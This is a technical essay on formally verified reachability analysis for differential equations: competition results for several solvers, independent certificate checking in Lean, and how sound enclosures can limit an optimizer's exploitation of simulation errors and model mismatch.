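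For the largest set, CORA had to switch from linear to polynomial approximations, and DynIBEX had to split the starting set 64 times. The splitting alone would roughly explain DynIBEX's jump from 29 to 1,820 seconds. JuliaReach's time stayed flat partly because its team used a Taylor series of order 7 for the smallest set and only order 3, with a much looser tolerance, for the others. JuliaReach's figures need some caution because Qian and Platzer could not confirm its certificates for this model.

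Checking a proof independently also takes more time and storage when W is larger. Qian and Platzer's checker took 31 seconds on Ariadne's proof with W = 0.01 and 586 seconds on the one with W = 0.1. The proof file grew from 16 to 163 megabytes.

### Uncertain coupling and stiff reactions

The two coupled Van der Pol oscillators have only four moving variables, but the strength b of the coupling between them is also unknown. It is constant and lies anywhere between 1 and 3. The tools must prove a limit on the velocities over 7 time units. JuliaReach did this in 0.4 seconds, CORA in 571 and DynIBEX in 1,028, while Ariadne would have needed too many splits to finish in a reasonable time. (One sentence in the competition report still lists CORA among the tools that failed, but the results table gives its time.)

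CORA's team says the tool needed the 13 pieces and the artificial surfaces because the coupling b is uncertain. b multiplies the distance between the two oscillators, which is also uncertain, and this makes the problem strongly nonlinear. Ariadne finished when Qian and Platzer ran a version with b fixed at 1.

DynIBEX's time of 1,028 seconds covers only part of the starting box. Its team followed five starting sets, each with one variable fixed at an extreme value, and halved them wherever the proof failed, which took 363 runs. Geretti and colleagues call this approach a partial worst-case analysis.

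The Robertson reaction is difficult for a different reason. Three substances with concentrations x, y and z react according to

x' = −0.4x + βyz, y' = 0.4x − βyz − γy², z' = γy².

The reaction starts from a single exact state, x = 1 and y = z = 0, so any width in the bounds comes from the method. In the hardest version, β is 10³ and γ is 10⁷. Early in the reaction, a small disturbance in y then dies out in about a quarter of a millisecond, but the tools have to follow the reaction for 40 seconds. Equations that mix such different time scales are called stiff. The teams tuned their tools to bound the sum x + y + z to within 10⁻⁵ at the end:

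| Tool | Time in seconds | Steps | Final width of x + y + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 594 | 123,675 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| CORA | 310 | 25,960 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DynIBEX | 6,432 | 147,066 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| JuliaReach | 217 | 320,181 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

DynIBEX took almost two hours, even though it used an implicit Runge–Kutta formula, which suits stiff equations. The Picard test is one likely reason. If disturbances in a variable die out at a rate L, a box around its resting value can pass the simple test only for steps of at most 1/L, however stable the formula is. Here that limit is about 0.25 milliseconds early on and rises later, and DynIBEX's average step was 0.27 milliseconds. CORA's average step was 1.5 milliseconds, probably because CORA treats the linear part of the equation separately, without a Picard test.

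### Ten variables and more

In the traffic problem, a car must follow a planned path without hitting obstacles or leaving the road. Five variables describe the car and five describe the plan. CORA proved safety in 152 seconds and DynIBEX in 573. JuliaReach took 32 seconds but solved an easier problem, because it can only treat the disturbances acting on the car as unknown constants. Its proof therefore does not cover disturbances that change over time, which the original problem allows.

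CORA took less time on this ten-variable problem than on the oscillator problem, which has five variables. The starting set is tiny, with the car's position known to within 2 millimetres, and feedback keeps pulling the car back towards the plan. The number of variables alone is therefore a poor predictor of computing time.

The largest problem is a power grid with 14 connection points. Its model has 15 differential equations for the generators and 27 algebraic equations that must hold at every instant. One generator fails at 0.1 seconds and recovers at 0.13 seconds. The tools must show that all possible states return to the starting set by 5 seconds.

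Only CORA solved the grid problem, in 299 seconds. Its team used knowledge of the grid to split the equations into two loosely connected groups when bounding the linearization error. They kept the full system for everything else to preserve the connections between the groups. DynIBEX computed only half a second of the motion. JuliaReach has no method for equations of this mixed type, and Ariadne accepts only a simpler form of them, so their missing results are not evidence of how well they scale.

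### Dividing the starting set

Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues note in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* that no existing algorithm for nonlinear systems is free of wrapping. Users therefore often resort to splitting, but cutting each of n variables into k parts gives kⁿ pieces, each needing its own run.

For the Laub–Loomis model, cutting the set with W = 0.1 into pieces with W = 0.01 would take 10⁷ runs. At 12 seconds each, DynIBEX would need almost four years on one processor. Cutting every variable in half would take only 128 runs, and DynIBEX's team used fewer splits than that. Splitting only the variables that cause most of the looseness often helps, but the user or the tool has to find them first.

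Methods that cover the state space with a grid have the same problem. One family solves a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation to find the states from which a controller can always avoid danger. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Geretti and colleagues do not time ordinary simulations, so the competition gives no direct ratio of flowpipe time to simulation time. A single simulation takes much less computation than a flowpipe, but it covers only one starting state and one sequence of disturbances. Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive search found quite easily.

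Some nonlinear systems have a structure that makes splitting unnecessary. In a monotone system, such as some models of road traffic, raising any starting value never lowers a later one. The trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of a starting box then bound all the others, however many variables there are. In other systems, some variables affect others without being affected by them. While a car's controls are held constant, for example, its speed and heading affect its position, but its position doesn't affect them. A tool can enclose speed and heading first and then use the results to enclose the position. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that such decompositions can handle loosely coupled systems with hundreds of variables. But treating variables separately can lose relations between them, which loosens the bounds.

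Graphics processors help by doing many of the calculations at once. Shen and Chou enclosed the motion of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 variables in total, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds in about the same computing time as for a single quadrotor. They add that as the dimension grows, tightness depends more on the system's structure and on splitting. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) reports controlling systems with up to 168 variables. It bounds the linearization error, but a guarantee about continuous motion also needs a bound on the truncation error.

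### Why linear systems reach thousands of variables

The competition also has a category for linear systems, x' = Ax + u, where A is a matrix and u is an uncertain input. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on linear systems (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) includes a test without expert tuning, for which the organizers generated random systems that the developers had never seen and placed unsafe states close to the reachable set. CORA solved a system with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds and one with 100 variables in 37 seconds. In the 2025 edition, the largest random system had 1,000 variables and took CORA 396 seconds. All the random systems in 2026 are strongly damped, so errors die out quickly, and a weakly damped system of the same size could be harder.

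CORA also enclosed the flow of heat through a block, modelled by the temperatures at 125,000 mesh points, in 1,193 seconds. No tool solved the version with a million points. Just storing a full matrix A for that version would take eight terabytes.

Linear equations are easier because they have an explicit solution. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, write it as

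x(t) = e^(At)·x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−s))·u(s) ds.

The matrix e^(Ah) moves every state forward by a time h, so a tool can compute it once and reuse it at every step. There is no linearization error, so a larger starting set doesn't need a more elaborate method. The two terms in the formula are independent, so the tool can enclose the effects of the starting state and the input separately and add the results.

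The tool doesn't even need to store the whole set, because a safety limit usually concerns one direction, such as the temperature at the centre of the block. The support function ρ(ℓ) of a set is the largest value of ℓ·x over all its states x, or how far the set extends in the direction ℓ. If a matrix M moves the set forward, the new set extends as far along ℓ as the old one did along Mᵀℓ. The tool can therefore trace one vector back to the starting set instead of moving thousands of generators forward.

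For example, let the oscillator start with x within 0.1 of 1 and v within 0.1 of 0. The direction of x at time t traces back to (cos t, sin t), so the largest possible position at that time is

cos t + 0.1·(|cos t| + |sin t|).

This is exact after any number of turns, whereas upright boxes would grow with each one. The tool still has to bound the motion between the times it checks.

Bjørn and colleagues use these properties to save steps. Their algorithm repeatedly squares a matrix to prepare matrices for successively doubled step sizes. It then takes the longest step for which it can still prove safety, going back to a shorter one if the proof fails. It consistently outperformed other leading methods on a set of large benchmarks, but it must be run again if the safety limit changes.

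According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, set-based methods can handle more than a billion variables for linear systems, hundreds for linear systems with switching, and tens for nonlinear systems. The largest figure depends on having few uncertain starting values and few quantities to check. In the heat problem, the whole heated region starts at a single unknown temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, so the starting set is a line segment in a space of 125,000 dimensions.

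The heat result also covers only the mesh equations. The highest temperature at the centre is 0.0297 on a mesh of 1,000 points, 0.0116 on one of 125,000 and 0.0101 on one of a million. Replacing a solid block with a mesh can therefore introduce an error far larger than the benchmark's suggested tolerance of 0.0001 for the proof, and enclosing the mesh solution over time does not reduce that error.

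### Proofs without integration

The right-hand sides of the three Robertson equations sum to zero, so x + y + z never changes. KeYmaera X proved this for all three versions in 0.2 seconds, and the proof holds for any constants, any starting state and all time. The tools that propagate sets took between 25 and 6,432 seconds to bound the same sum to within 10⁻⁵ at one moment.

But a flowpipe shows how much of each substance is left after 40 seconds, and the conservation law doesn't. When no such law answers the question, KeYmaera X has to certify enclosures as well, which is slow. For the Laub–Loomis model, it took 12.7 seconds and 23 million proof steps to cover only the first 0.1 of the 20 time units.

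A barrier function, which no trajectory can cross from the safe side, is a weaker requirement than a conservation law. *PRoTECT* (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) presents a tool that searches for polynomial barrier functions. To show that a polynomial is never negative, the tool tries to write it as a sum of squares. For instance, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it is never negative. An optimizer can search for suitable coefficients directly, without checking individual states.

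PRoTECT found a barrier for the Laub–Loomis model in 4.4 seconds for each of the three starting sets, and the result holds for all future time instead of only 20 time units. For the coupled oscillators, it took 338 seconds and needed a barrier that changes over time. Its conditions hold only to within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷, so a strict proof would need a further check.

Finding a barrier function also takes more computation in higher dimensions. A general polynomial of degree 4 has 330 coefficients in seven variables and 316,251 in fifty. If the search fails, the system may be unsafe, or it may need a barrier of higher degree or one that isn't a polynomial. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) describes a related difficulty in computing the largest set of states that a system can stay in forever. The standard procedure usually doesn't finish in finite time, and it takes so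 much computation that it is limited to systems with few variables.

A barrier proves that the system never enters a forbidden region, but it does not show where the system is at a given time, when it arrives somewhere or how far apart its possible states are. PRoTECT therefore could not solve the Robertson problem, which requires a width at a fixed time. It also could not handle the traffic problem, because it accepts only polynomial equations and the car's motion involves sines and cosines.

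## Can a tool's guarantee be wrong?

A tool's guarantee can be wrong because the theorems behind enclosures are about the method, not the program that implements it. They apply to the program only if it rounds every interval outwards, checks every condition and calls libraries that work. If it fails to do any of these, it can still return a narrow, plausible enclosure without any warning.

### How a program loses the guarantee

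Ordinary machine arithmetic computes 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1. An interval program has to round the upper endpoint up to the next machine number, about 1 + 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If it uses ordinary rounding, it returns [1, 1], which does not contain the true sum.

The way a program evaluates a formula can also affect the result. George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026), in *FloatLib*, give an example using numbers with 16 significant bits. The exact value of (1 + 2⁻⁹)·(1 − 2⁻⁹) − 1 is −2⁻¹⁸. A fused multiply-add rounds once, at the end, and returns this value. A separate multiplication rounds the product to 1, so the subtraction gives 0.

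A proof that an algorithm is correct may not hold for the compiled program. In September 2026, the developers of musl, a C library, discussed a new fused multiply-add routine. One contributor reported that an SMT solver had proved the algorithm correct. Nagy (2026) replied on the mailing list that the code was still incorrect under some "fast-math" flags, compiler options that relax exact rounding rules for speed. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* warns that designers can very easily build an unsound analysis tool by accident, for instance by modelling machine arithmetic inaccurately.

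A missing check can also make a guarantee wrong. A program that substitutes one Taylor model into another without testing the range can produce an interval that doesn't contain the true value, as in the earlier example of e^(cos x). Some checks pass when they should fail. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"), and any greater-than comparison with NaN is false. If a program reports danger only when a bound exceeds the limit, it will report that the system is safe when the bound is NaN.

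Some bugs cause visible failures. While moving KeYmaera X to a new version of its programming language, the developers introduced a bug that affected the traffic benchmark. Geretti and colleagues report that the proof succeeds, but KeYmaera X then compares the proved statement with the requested one, finds a difference and rejects the result. The tool therefore failed the benchmark without producing a false proof.

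### Seventeen certificates

Qian and Platzer tested the output of three tools that use Taylor models: Ariadne, Flow* and JuliaReach. For each run they extracted a certificate, a file containing the Taylor models for every step and the domains on which they are supposed to hold. A separate program written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, then checks that:

1. the first step covers all the starting states;
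2. the values of each right model lie inside the domain of the left model;
3. each step passes the Picard test with some margin;
4. the set at the end of each step lies inside the starting set of the next;
5. every state in the flowpipe meets the safety condition.

The test problems were ten safety questions with polynomial equations, from the past ten years of the ARCH competition. At least one tool solved eight of them, which gave 17 certificates. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne:

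| Problem | Steps | Certificate size (MiB) | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 372 | 5.7 | 16 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 1,427 | 229 | 399 |
| Laub–Loomis, W = 0.01 | 217 | 16 | 31 |
| Laub–Loomis, W = 0.05 | 375 | 77 | 138 |
| Laub–Loomis, W = 0.1 | 329 | 163 | 586 |
| Robertson, mildest version | 10,001 | 61 | 103 |
| Robertson, middle version | 66,147 | 421 | 759 |
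| Robertson, hardest version | 134,888 | 767 | 1,833 |

It rejected all four certificates from Flow* and all five from JuliaReach. In eight of the nine, the first step failed the Picard test. Three of the JuliaReach runs used that tool's settings from the 2026 competition, while Qian and Platzer chose the Flow* settings themselves.

A rejection doesn't show that an enclosure is false, because the Picard test can fail for a correct guess. Qian and Platzer say the rejected enclosures might still be valid, although they know of no other argument that would justify them. A mistake in extracting the certificates could also cause rejections.

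Neither doubt applies to two further tests on x' = x², in which Qian and Platzer ran the original software without extracting anything.

In the first, Flow* started from the interval [7/8, 9/8] and took one step of 1/1024 with Taylor models of order 2. It gave an upper bound of about 1.12623719 for the whole step. The solution that starts at 9/8 reaches about 1.12623732 just before the end of the step, so the bound is too low by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Qian and Platzer then used Flow* to check whether x stays below about 1.12623727, which lies between these two numbers. Flow* returned SAFE, although the exact solution exceeds the limit.

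In the second, they called JuliaReach's validated solver directly, starting at x = 1. The solver reached t = 1/8 in five steps without giving a warning and returned an interval from about 1.14285534 to 1.14285536. The true value is 8/7 ≈ 1.14285714, which is above the upper end by about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, or 76 times the width of the interval. The settings were coarse, with a tolerance of 10⁻³, but in a sound program coarse settings widen the interval without excluding the true value. The four-term Taylor step worked out earlier for the same problem gave a much wider interval that does contain 8/7.

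As of early December 2026, the developers of Flow* and JuliaReach do not appear to have published a reply or a fix. Qian and Platzer say they want to show why independent checking is needed, not to criticize the tools.

These results don't overturn the competition verdicts. The two known errors are tiny compared with most safety margins, and CORA, which works differently, reached many of the same conclusions. The verdict on the "less robust" double pendulum controller may well be correct, but it is less secure because only CROWN-Reach, which relies on Flow*, and JuliaReach proved it.

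### Proving the solver correct

One remedy is to prove that the solver never returns a false enclosure. The best-known example concerns Tucker's proof about the Lorenz system in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (2002). The proof used a C++ program that applied interval arithmetic with directed rounding. Nobody had formally verified the program, and Tucker later found and fixed some bugs in it.

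*A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) presents a solver written and proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. It combines a Runge–Kutta method with affine arithmetic. Immler used it to confirm all 400 entries in Tucker's data, each of which describes where trajectories from a small rectangle return and how they stretch. This took about 132 hours of processor time, or six and a half hours on 22 cores. Tucker's program took about 30 hours of processor time on a different machine.

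The proofs took far more work than the program. Tucker's solver has 3,800 lines of code and uses an interval library of about 8,900 lines. Immler's formal development has at least 43,500 lines. Only 3,000 of those are specific to the Lorenz system, and the rest can be used for other equations.

Immler verified only part of Tucker's proof. Tucker's separate argument for the region near the origin takes up more than 24 pages, and Immler's solver assumes the resulting bounds without proving them. Immler also left the last step, from the numerical bounds to the existence of a chaotic attractor, for future work.

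*Computing Solutions for Systems of Multivariate Ordinary Differential Equations in Rocq* (Thies, 2026) presents a newer solver that uses the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The solver computes the Taylor series of the solution one coefficient at a time. A formal proof establishes that the series converges and gives a bound on the truncation error, which the user can make as small as desired. Thies also provides a faster version based on interval arithmetic. The earlier *A Coq Formalization of Taylor Models and Power Series for Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (Park and Thies, 2024) used exact real arithmetic, which has no rounding error.

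With this approach, anyone who changes the algorithm must also repair the proof. That is a serious obstacle for tools such as Flow*, CORA and JuliaReach, whose developers keep adding features and improving speed.

### Checking each answer

The alternative is to leave the solver unverified and check what it returns. When solvers for Boolean logic report that a formula has no solution, they already produce a proof that a small verified program checks. Qian and Platzer's checker does the same for flowpipes. They proved in Lean that whenever the checker accepts a certificate for a safety statement, the statement is true. The certificate can therefore come from any source, including a faulty solver.

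Checking the three Laub–Loomis problems took between 1.3 and 2 times as long as Ariadne's computation in the competition, which ran on different hardware. A second checker, built into KeYmaera X, is far slower because it passes each arithmetic question to a general-purpose solver. It took 459 seconds to check the first ten steps of the mildest Robertson problem. At that rate, all 10,001 steps would take more than five days, compared with 103 seconds in Lean.

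*Verified Numerics to Solve Differential Equations* (Mehta, 2026) divided the work similarly for a small example, f' = f·(1 − f) with f(0) = 0.5. An ordinary Julia program computed a polynomial of degree 21, and Lean then proved that the polynomial stays within 0.0143 of the solution for times between −2.5 and 2.5.

While writing the formal proof, Mehta found a gap in the notes it followed, which gave no details for one error bound. Multiplying two polynomials of degree 21 produces terms of up to degree 42, so a rigorous bound had to cover more terms than the notes allowed for. The corrected bound was too large for the proof to work, so Mehta had to use a longer polynomial approximation.

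Qian and Platzer's checker covers only polynomial equations and flowpipes made of Taylor models, so, like PRoTECT, it can't check the traffic problem. CORA's zonotopes and DynIBEX's Runge–Kutta enclosures would need new kinds of certificate, which Qian and Platzer leave for future work. Their proof format also covers only continuous motion, not jumps between modes.

### What still has to be trusted

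Lean normally accepts a theorem only after its kernel, a relatively small program, has checked the proof. Checking many thousands of flowpipe steps this way would be slow, so Qian and Platzer use compiled evaluation, in which Lean compiles the checker into machine code and runs it. If the checker returns "true", Lean adds that result as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof.

When a proof relies on compiled code, a user has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel, according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference. Libraries can also tell the compiler to replace a definition with faster code, and if the replacement behaves differently, Lean may accept a false theorem. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Carneiro (2025) objected that this amounts to trusting an unlimited set of extensions to the compiler. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that gives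 each compiled result its own named axiom. Users can now see where a proof relies on compiled code, but they still have to trust that code.

FloatLib reduces this risk for the checker's arithmetic. George and colleagues proved that each of its certified fast implementations gives the same result as the definition for every input, including infinities and NaN. They also ran more than 102 million independent test cases without finding a difference. In the same project, they found rounding bugs in SoftPosit, a library for another number format.

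Immler's solver requires similar trust. Isabelle translates it into the programming language Standard ML, and nobody has verified that translation or the compiler. Both approaches also depend on the hardware working correctly.

Like dReal, a proof assistant can't check whether a formula describes the intended machine. Certificates of several hundred megabytes are far too long for a person to read. Qian and Platzer's checker therefore takes a short safety statement from the user, which a person can at least compare with the machine.

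### Why an optimizer makes small errors matter

In the Flow* example, the answer is wrong only for limits between about 1.12623719 and 1.12623732. An engineer choosing a limit at random from a range 0.1 wide would have about a one in 760,000 chance of hitting this window. But if an optimizer scores higher as the design gets closer to the limit, and the verifier's result determines how close it may get, the optimizer will push the design until the computed bound reaches the limit. If that bound is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ too low, the true motion will exceed the limit.

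A violation of that size is harmless in most machines, but it can grow. If a solver continued from JuliaReach's false enclosure and made no further mistakes, the original error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ would grow to about 1.4 by the time x reached 1,000, because solutions of x' = x² separate quickly. An optimizer can also search for designs that make the error larger. The error from a missing check has no limit, unlike the truncation error of a correct program, which a theorem bounds. An optimizer could exploit a verifier that mishandles NaN, much as one exploited the overflow in Feldt's aircraft simulator.

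Verifiers for neural networks have had comparable gaps between exact and floating-point arithmetic, as Murray (2026) shows in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

Proof checking suits this situation because Qian and Platzer's theorem covers every possible certificate, including one that an optimizer found by searching for weaknesses. The remaining risk is in the trusted code. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking them with several independent kernels. Those kernels can recheck the general theorem about the checker, but they can't repeat the compiled run that each certificate needs.

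Time is also a constraint. Checking 10,000 candidate designs one after another would take about 44 hours, even at 16 seconds each, the shortest time in the table. It is more practical to search with a fast, unverified tool and check only the designs that someone intends to use.

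## Do enclosures close a world model to discretization exploits?

A correct enclosure covers every case the user has specified. The user fixes a policy, a set X₀ of starting states, a range W of disturbances and a final time T, called the horizon. The solver then returns a set R(t) for each instant, such that

x(t) ∈ R(t) for every starting state in X₀, every disturbance that stays within W, and every t from 0 to T.

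Here x(t) is the exact solution of the stated equations under that policy.

Suppose a checker scores a policy by its worst result anywhere in R(t). Since R(t) contains every true state, this score is never higher than the policy's worst result under the equations. Truncation error can lower the score by widening R(t), but it can't raise it. The guarantee is as strong for the best of a million policies the optimizer has tried as it is for a single candidate.

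In the oscillator example from the first section, suppose the optimizer earns a reward if the weight, released from x = 1, hits a bell at x = −1.5. With explicit Euler and steps of 0.1, the simulated weight passes the bell at time 9.2. Suppose also that the starting position and velocity are each uncertain by 0.1, and that an unknown force of up to 0.01 acts throughout. In the plane of x and v, the state starts at most 1.105 from the origin, and the force can add at most 0.01 to that distance per unit of time. So no true solution gets further than 1.205 from the origin in 10 time units, and any enclosure that exceeds the reachable set by less than 0.29 proves that the weight can't reach the bell in that time.

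Enclosures also catch errors in the other direction. Implicit Euler removes energy, so its simulated weight turns back at about −0.85 and misses an obstacle at −0.9 that the real weight hits. A sound enclosure has to include the true turning point at −1, so it can't certify this motion as safe.

### Three designs compared

The simplest design leaves the training simulator unchanged and checks each finished policy against the differential equations. The check can include the policy's response to each state, so the bounds can be fairly tight. For example, in the traffic problem that Geretti and colleagues describe, the equations include the car's feedback rule, and the tools must also prove that the steering and acceleration it commands stay within the car's limits. But an optimizer may find only exploits during its search, so that every finished policy fails the check.

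Another design computes one enclosure that allows any control input within a range. It covers every policy whose inputs stay in that range, including ones nobody has trained yet, but it is looser. If the oscillator has a motor that can push with a force between −0.1 and 0.1, a policy that always pushes against the motion makes the weight turn at −0.8, then 0.6, then −0.4. A policy that always pushes with the motion makes it turn at −1.2, 1.4 and −1.6, all within 10 time units. An enclosure for any input has to contain both motions, so it can't be used to prove that the braking policy stays within 1.5.

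For this design, the inputs must be free to vary over time. If a tool treated the motor's force as an unknown constant, as JuliaReach treats disturbances, it could prove that the weight stays within 1.2. The proof would be correct for constant forces, but a policy that pushes in time with the swing would push the weight past 1.2.

The remaining option is to keep the fast simulator and treat its error as a bounded disturbance. For Euler's rule, the standard textbook bound on the error after time T is

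(hM / 2L) · (e^(LT) − 1),

where M limits the size of the solution's second derivative and L limits how quickly the rate of change f varies between neighbouring states. For the oscillator, M and L are both 1. With h = 0.1 and T = 10, the bound is 0.05 · (22,026 − 1), or about 1,100. The actual error is about 0.65, so the bound is about 1,700 times too large.

The bound is loose because it assumes every error grows as fast as L permits. For the oscillator, one Euler step multiplies an existing error by only √1.01, about 1.005, and adds at most h²/2 = 0.005 of new error. Summing these contributions over 100 steps gives a bound of 0.646, almost exactly the actual error.

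This matters for the cost of a proof. To show that the oscillator's amplitude stays below 1.5, the simulated amplitude plus the error bound must be below 1.5. The textbook bound requires about 220,000 steps for this, while the sharper one requires about 225. (Both figures ignore a small allowance for the motion between steps.)

The error bound also has to cover every motion the optimizer might choose. A spring that oscillates three times as fast has a second derivative nine times as large for the same amplitude, so a bound based on slow motion would fail for the twitching that Sims's swimmers used. This design therefore still requires the hard part of a validated solver's work, which is finding sharp bounds for all the states a policy may visit. Its advantage is that it can correct the reward as well as the safety check, by subtracting the largest possible error from each score.

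An ordinary simulator can report that an unsafe policy is safe, with no sign of the mistake in its output. A sound checker that uses enclosures instead returns "not proved", both for unsafe policies and for safe ones whose enclosures are too loose. At h = 0.1, even the sharp error bound only shows that the oscillator's amplitude is below 2.29, so the checker can't prove a limit of 1.5, although the true amplitude is 1. The engineer can then shorten the steps or reject the policy. However, if the checker often can't prove useful policies safe, people may be tempted to override it.

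No published system appears to have used enclosures specifically to stop an optimizer from exploiting time-stepping errors, although related work may exist under another name, such as robust control. The closest match is Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's energy test, which can show that a simulator is wrong but doesn't bound the true solution. The methods that train controllers against flowpipes aim for tighter bounds, and their published tests don't measure whether exploits disappear.

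### What an optimizer can still exploit

The guarantee covers only the stated equations, so an optimizer can still exploit any difference between them and the real machine. If the model overstates a motor's strength by 20%, the solver will compute every enclosure with the extra strength. When a known parameter's value is uncertain, the solver can enclose the results for a whole range of values. If the oscillator's stiffness could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, a weight released from x = 1 stays between −1 and 1, but its position at time 10 could be anywhere from −1.00 to −0.49. This method doesn't cover effects the equations leave out, such as a joint that bends under load, because there is no parameter to vary.

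Contact models can contain exploits unrelated to time steps. One of the spring-and-damper models that Tang and Althoff fitted to a robot hitting a plate has a stiffness of about 36,500 newtons per metre and damping of about 175 newton-seconds per metre. In this model, a steady push of 300 newtons, the safety limit in their example, moves the tool 8 millimetres into the plate. When the tool pulls away at 0.2 m/s, the damping term exceeds the spring force over the last millimetre, so the plate pulls on the tool. Both effects are part of the model's exact solution, so even a perfect enclosure includes them. An optimizer could use them to reach through a thin wall or cling to a surface.

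Smoothed friction has a similar flaw. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) models dry friction in the joints of an industrial robot as a constant times tanh(20v), where v is the joint's velocity in radians per second. This avoids the jump at zero velocity, but it also makes the friction vanish when the joint is at rest. With no other resistance, a load equal to half the friction limit keeps the modelled joint turning at about 0.027 radians (1.6 degrees) per second, while a real joint would stay still. In a long enough run, a policy could use this creep to move something that would really stay in place.

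An enclosure also says nothing about what happens after its time horizon ends. A car driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 101 metres away passes a five-second safety check and hits the wall 0.05 seconds later. An optimizer rewarded only for those five seconds gains nothing by braking. The user can close this gap by requiring the enclosure to end inside a safe set that the system provably never leaves, if such a set can be found.

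An optimizer can also exploit the reward if an ordinary simulator computes it. With Euler's rule, an optimizer can earn more reward by choosing a faster spring, as the first section showed. The true amplitude is 1 for every spring, so checking that it stays below 1.5 doesn't prevent this. The reward also has to come from an enclosure, for example as a guaranteed lower bound like the one Wendl and colleagues compute for sensor errors.

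### Fitting the model around measurements

Reachset conformance addresses wrong equations by enlarging the set of outputs the model can reach. The model is reachset-conformant if, at every time step and in every test case, this set includes all the outputs the real system can produce. If a conformant model can't reach an unsafe output, neither can the system. In practice, engineers can check conformance only against the outputs they have measured.

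Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff add unknown terms, each with a size limit, to the starting state, inputs and equations of an ordinary model. A linear program then finds the smallest limits for which every recorded run fits inside the model. An extra allowance covers the error from linearizing the model.

This procedure can also account for truncation error. In a test on data from a real industrial robot, the model advances in 0.1-second steps with a simple formula, which causes part of the mismatch with the recordings. The fitted limits cover this part along with friction, noise and any other source of mismatch. The method effectively treats the simulator's error as a disturbance, but it measures the error instead of proving a bound on it.

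The guarantee is statistical. With n recorded runs and d adjustable limits, the model contains on average at least a fraction 1 − d/(n + 1) of new runs. For the robot, with 200 runs and seven limits, the guaranteed fraction is 96.5%, and in tests the model contained about 98%. For a pendulum with five limits, 500 runs are enough to guarantee 95% coverage with a chance of error below one in a million. Guaranteeing 98% coverage with about the same chance of error takes about 1,160 runs.

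These figures assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Lützow and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't hold when operating conditions change, and an optimizer changes them whenever it finds a new way to act. Even if only 2% of ordinary runs fall outside the model, an optimizer that gains from the model's mistakes can learn to produce such runs. A proved enclosure doesn't have this weakness with respect to its own equations, because it covers every case.

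Experiments show that such models can hold between the conditions they were fitted to but fail beyond them. Tang and Althoff fitted a model to robot impacts at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. It also contained all the measurements at three speeds in between, but it did not capture impacts at 0.25 m/s well, because the larger force tilted the robot's mounting. Adding a single recording at 0.25 m/s fixed this but made the model less precise, since the allowance for error in the measured contact force rose from about 154 to 240 newtons.

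Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, found a similar limitation on a test bench for car brakes. They fitted a model to six braking runs under different temperatures and surface conditions, and it also enclosed two runs not used in the fitting. When they doubled a gain in the pressure controller, the brake pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the new behaviour was partly outside the model. Updating the model with one new run enlarged two of its limits, from 1.30 to 1.71 and from 0.27 to 0.73. They say a useful guarantee would need considerably more than eight runs and more varied inputs.

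A doubled gain is a small change compared with what an optimizer might try. One response is to run each new controller on the real machine, add the recordings to the data and refit the model before designing the next one. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) design controllers this way in *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* and report that starting with little data makes later rounds much more likely to reveal behaviour outside the model. Each round also requires running a controller before the model is known to cover it, which may be unacceptable if the first failure could be serious.

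The brake paper also proves that connecting conformant component models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop produces a conformant combined model. If five components each come in four versions, an engineer can analyse 20 component models instead of 1,024 complete systems. The combined model is looser than one fitted to the whole system, because it ignores how errors in different components are related.

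### The case for verified world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a similar approach for advanced AI in general. Its framework has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves how well the system meets the specification according to the world model. The world model should cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. A flowpipe tool would be part of the verifier.

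Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't rule out failures in situations nobody has tested. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but this estimate may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

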